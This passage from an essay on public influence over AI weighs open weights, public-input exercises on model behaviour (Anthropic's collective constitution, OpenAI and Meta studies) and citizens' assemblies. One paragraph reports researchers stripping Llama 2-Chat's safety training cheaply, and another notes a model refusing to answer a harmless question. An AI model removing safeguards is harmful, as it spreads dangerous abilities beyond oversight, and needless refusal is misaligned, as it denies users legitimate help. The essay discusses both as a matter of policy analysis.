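Publishing weights is the hardest of these concessions to reverse, because the developer can't take back a model once thousands of people have a copy. A hospital can keep using a version it trusts, and researchers can examine the model without the developer's permission.

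Lovén objects that open weights alone mostly help whoever owns the chips. By a rough calculation, a city could rent enough chips to serve its residents for about $19 per person a year. OpenAI served its billion or so users with around half of its 1.74 million H100 equivalents, or one chip for every 1,150 users. At the same ratio, a city of a million people would need about 870 chips, which would cost $19 million a year to rent at $2.50 per chip per hour.

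A city could afford that if its residents mainly used a chatbot, although agents that work for hours would need far more. It could not afford to train the next model. A public body that relies on open weights therefore depends on some developer continuing to publish them, and the developer can stop at any time. The city would then keep its current model while the best closed ones moved further ahead. Lovén proposes combining the two instruments, for example by requiring public computing centres to provide open models. Without such a rule, a centre might spend public money renting closed models from the same companies it was meant to reduce dependence on.

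The strongest argument against open weights is that they spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones. A company that hosts a model can block an account or repair a faulty safeguard, but it can do neither for a copy on someone else's computer. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200 while keeping most of its abilities. A later model may resist that method, but its developer cannot recall the released weights if someone finds another way to remove the safety training.

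Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that researchers should measure the extra risk from open models, meaning what a criminal could do with one but not with a search engine or other existing tools. They found too little evidence to judge this risk for most kinds of misuse. The American government reached a similar conclusion in 2024 and recommended monitoring open models instead of restricting them. Both assessments covered models much weaker than today's, so they offer little reassurance about a model that can plan a cyberattack by itself.

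If open models continue to trail the best closed ones by about four months, keeping one closed model private only delays the spread of its abilities. The delay can still help if defenders use it to fix software before attackers get equivalent tools. A public computing centre could also let outside researchers study a dangerous model on the centre's machines without giving them a copy. This would preserve some independent scrutiny, but most people would have to trust whoever ran the centre.

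## Giving the public a say in how models behave

An AI developer can let the public help decide how its models behave without sharing its profits or its model weights. Developers usually describe the behaviour they want in a document, such as Anthropic's "constitution" or OpenAI's "Model Spec", and train their models to follow it. Since 2023, several developers have asked members of the public what models should and shouldn't do.

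American cities did something similar in the 1960s, when a federal programme required them to involve poor residents in rebuilding their neighbourhoods. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the programme, thought much of this involvement was empty. Her paper *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) ranks eight kinds of participation by how much power people get. The lowest two are manipulation and therapy, in which officials hold meetings to win residents over or to treat their anger as the problem. The next three are informing, consultation and placation, in which people learn of a decision, give an opinion or sit on a committee, but officials can overrule them. Arnstein called these three tokenism. The top three give residents power. In a partnership, officials need residents' agreement. Under delegated power, residents have the deciding say over a particular programme, and under citizen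 control they run it.

The ladder measures power, not the quality of decisions. A company might improve a model by consulting people who have no power over it.

### A constitution written by a thousand Americans

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The sample left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without that filter had produced poor data.

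Participants used Polis, a website where people write short statements and vote on each other's. The researchers seeded it with 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators then cut the list to 275, removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything.

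To choose among the rest, the researchers used software that sorted voters into two groups, each made up of people with similar opinions. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other that did. If one group were twice as large as the other, a statement backed by everyone in the larger group and 70% of the smaller one would have the support of 90% of all voters. It would still fail, because its score would be 0.70 and the cutoff was 0.723.

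*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) warns that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. That is only partly right, because a little over a quarter of either group could block a statement, though a view held by only 5% of each group could not get in.

The researchers set the cutoff so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. About half of the ideas overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

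Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored almost the same on language and mathematics tests, but the public's model showed less bias on all nine social characteristics tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model was also more likely to decline to give political opinions. The researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution, and they left the models to settle any conflict between principles.

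The exercise had one known effect on a product. In its documentation for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic reported adding a principle from the public's constitution about understanding and accommodating people with disabilities. Anthropic was free to change its list of principles, and has since replaced it with a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). Both lead authors work for the company, and the document credits many Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers.

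### Rankings and discussion groups

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. OpenAI chose prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, rather than writing rules. An OpenAI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, but less often on political content, sexual or graphic material and criticism of conspiracy theories.

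This figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches participants' preferences. OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so it may have ranked some responses highly because people like them rather than because the Spec requires them. Participants could also choose only from the responses OpenAI offered.

Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. One concern was that looser rules might allow large-scale manipulation, which participants had no reason to consider because they judged one conversation at a time. This concern is sensible, but participants never got to answer it, and OpenAI didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they meant. OpenAI also warned that it was less likely to change the rules that take priority over all others,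 so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

Meta gave people more time to think. In October 2023 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They read briefing materials, discussed chatbots in small online groups, questioned experts and took the same survey before and after. Most accepted chatbots that draw on past conversations or talk like a person, as long as users know.

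Rose (2026) reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that Meta's programme, which he helped to run, has grown into a joint effort by several companies. He concedes that many early experiments of this kind were seen as "nice to have" and had little connection to the main decisions.

| Exercise | Who set the question | Who could ignore the answer | Known effect on a deployed model | Place on Arnstein's ladder |
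|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | The researchers, though participants wrote most of the statements | Anthropic | One principle in Claude 3 | Consultation |
| OpenAI's study, 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI promised changes to the Model Spec, but outsiders can't easily tell how they affected its models | Consultation |
| Meta's forum, 2023 | Meta and Stanford | Meta | None that outsiders can easily trace | Consultation |

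Much of the new work in 2026 comes from governments and civic groups. Rose mentions a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, Washington, and a series of panels in Utah, both meant to inform public policy. They may influence laws, but they have no authority over a company's model.

Governments can also ask narrow questions. Canada gave the public 30 days to comment on its AI strategy, and only three of the consultation's 26 questions concerned safety and public trust, according to CityNews' *Critics, pollsters warn Canadians are wary of AI* (2026). In a poll the previous August, 85% of Canadians wanted governments to regulate AI tools. More than 160 people and organisations signed a letter rejecting the government's approach, and in January some of the critics opened their own "people's consultation". They could ask better questions, but the government could still ignore the answers.

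### Proposals that would bind someone

Carvalho wants to choose some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens chose many of its officials. Suppose 20 of a legislature's 100 seats go to randomly chosen citizens. If the elected members split 40 to 40, the citizens decide the vote. They didn't need campaign money to get their seats, so a super PAC has little to offer them.

These legislators may lack expertise, though, and they have no voters to answer to. Carvalho accepts these drawbacks because he expects AI to supply much of the expertise, which would make protecting citizens from a narrow elite the harder problem. But legislators who depend on AI for advice also depend on whoever trained it, so a company could influence them without paying them.

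In *Open Democracy* (2020), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues for giving randomly chosen citizens the central role in making laws. Landemore, Sorota and Tang apply random selection to governing AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (2023).

A more modest proposal would use the government's power as a customer. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans chosen by lot for two-year terms. After three months of training, the members would choose three constitutions for AI models from those submitted by developers, research organisations and any member of the public with 100,000 signatures. Federal contracts would go only to developers whose models followed one of the three.

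The council would have delegated power over what the government buys. A developer could refuse and give up the contracts, though Frazier expects few will. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded four developers contracts worth up to $200 million each. At its October 2026 rate, Anthropic earns that much in about a day. Federal business may have grown since, but Frazier hopes private customers will insist on the same standard, which would give the council much more influence.

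An assembly can leave some decisions to officials. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that citizens could set limits in advance for officials who have to respond quickly to an emergency, such as an AI system attacking a hospital, when 100 people wouldn't have time to deliberate. Citizens could then judge afterwards whether institutions had acted legitimately.

Professional bodies already have binding power over their members. A medical board could forbid doctors to act on a model's diagnosis without checking it, and revoke the licence of any who did. In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Belshaw quotes the writer Alex Chalmers, who argues that such bodies should govern AI in the fields they know. AI companies would then have to satisfy many authorities and couldn't get their way by capturing a single regulator. But a professional body might restrict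 a useful model to protect its members' fees.

### How often governments take the advice

Most citizens' assemblies can only advise. In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* (2020), the OECD examined nearly 300 assemblies and similar bodies, but found out what happened to the recommendations in only 55 cases. In about three-quarters of those cases, the authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations. The overall rate is probably lower, since an authority that ignores an assembly has little reason to record what it did with the recommendations.

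Such counts also give the same weight to a new cycle lane as to a carbon tax. *Cherry-picking Participation* (2018), by Joan Font and colleagues, followed proposals from participatory processes in Spanish towns and found that local governments were less likely to adopt those that were expensive or challenged existing policy. A recommendation to delay a profitable AI model would be expensive and would also challenge existing policy.

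Estimates of how many proposals from France's citizens' climate assembly became policy vary widely depending on who is counting. In 2019 and 2020, the assembly's 150 members, chosen by lot, drew up 149 proposals, which President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". Vergne, who is campaigning for such assemblies, claims in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* that more than 60% are now policy. The environmental news site Reporterre counted about 10% in 2021, but its count was earlier and didn't give credit for proposals that the government had weakened. The members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their proposals.

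Assemblies have achieved more when a public vote followed. Irish assemblies recommended legalising same-sex marriage and ending the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters approved both, by 62% in 2015 and 66% in 2018. But the government decides which recommendations go to a referendum, and it never held one on the recommendation to lower the voting age to 16. In British Columbia, the government promised beforehand to hold a referendum on whatever voting system an assembly recommended. In 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the assembly's choice, but the government had required 60%, so the province kept its existing system.

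### Is participation the right remedy?

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that AI needs more participation. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), he argues that participation duplicates the work of existing institutions and takes time that people with demanding lives don't have. He also thinks participants may overlook moral problems. He would prefer to make the agencies that carry out laws more democratic.

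Selection by lot partly answers the point about time, because it takes a lot of time from only a few people, and a government can pay them. His point about duplication is weaker for AI than for most industries, since legislatures have left most decisions about models to companies. But his remedy has an advantage over everything in the table above, because a company can't abolish a government agency.

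Others worry that consultation makes a company's power look more acceptable without reducing it. OpenAI says a key goal of its study was to make its decisions more legitimate, but admits that a largely automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that Claude's constitution is so thorough that it appears to settle questions the public should still be debating. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* includes warnings that people can take part online without influencing decisions unless institutions commit to acting on their input.

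Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* suggests that the heads of AI companies may be best placed to organise a global deliberation, since they could use their products to put the same question to hundreds of millions of people in a week. But they would also choose the question and decide what to do with the answer, so asking more people wouldn't solve the problem of concentrated control.

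Still, consultation can make a company's choices easier to criticise. OpenAI published its participants' responses, so outsiders can look for places where the company went against them. Critics who use this evidence well can cause OpenAI some embarrassment.

The objection that ordinary people know too little about the technology has been tested before. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for experiments that combined genes from different species, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents to examine the risks. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) recounts that the members included a nurse, a nun, an engineer and a former mayor. After months of hearings, they recommended allowing the research with safeguards much like those leading scientists had proposed, and the city council made the safeguards law the next year.

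Observer credits these clear rules with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. Having Harvard and MIT in the city must have helped at least as much. But the case shows that residents without scientific training can reach a competent decision if they have enough time and hear from experts who disagree. The residents also had the backing of a council that could stop the research, and Harvard couldn't easily move its biologists to another town.

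### Who decides how fast to build

Chalmers concedes that rules about the use of AI can't change the fact that a few companies make the most powerful models. The exercises at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta didn't cover the production of models either. The companies asked participants how a chatbot should behave, but not whether to train a more powerful one.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang do want the public to address production. They propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI companies and national governments. They think companies and countries would prefer to slow down together but don't trust each other to do it. Outside evaluators could check whether a developer was keeping its promise, but rivals might not believe evaluators the developer had brought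 in. An assembly could be a witness that all sides trust.

Suppose two developers each gain 10 if both slow down, 6 if they race regardless of what the other does, and nothing if they slow down alone. Each should slow down if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will too. If an assembly's statement raised both developers' estimates of that chance from 50% to 70%, both would slow down without being forced.

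The result changes if a developer that races while its rival waits can take most of the market. If racing alone were worth 12, each developer would do better by racing even if it trusted its rival completely. Preventing this would require something to lower the payoff from racing by at least 2, for example a fine, but an assembly independent of every government would have no means of collecting one.
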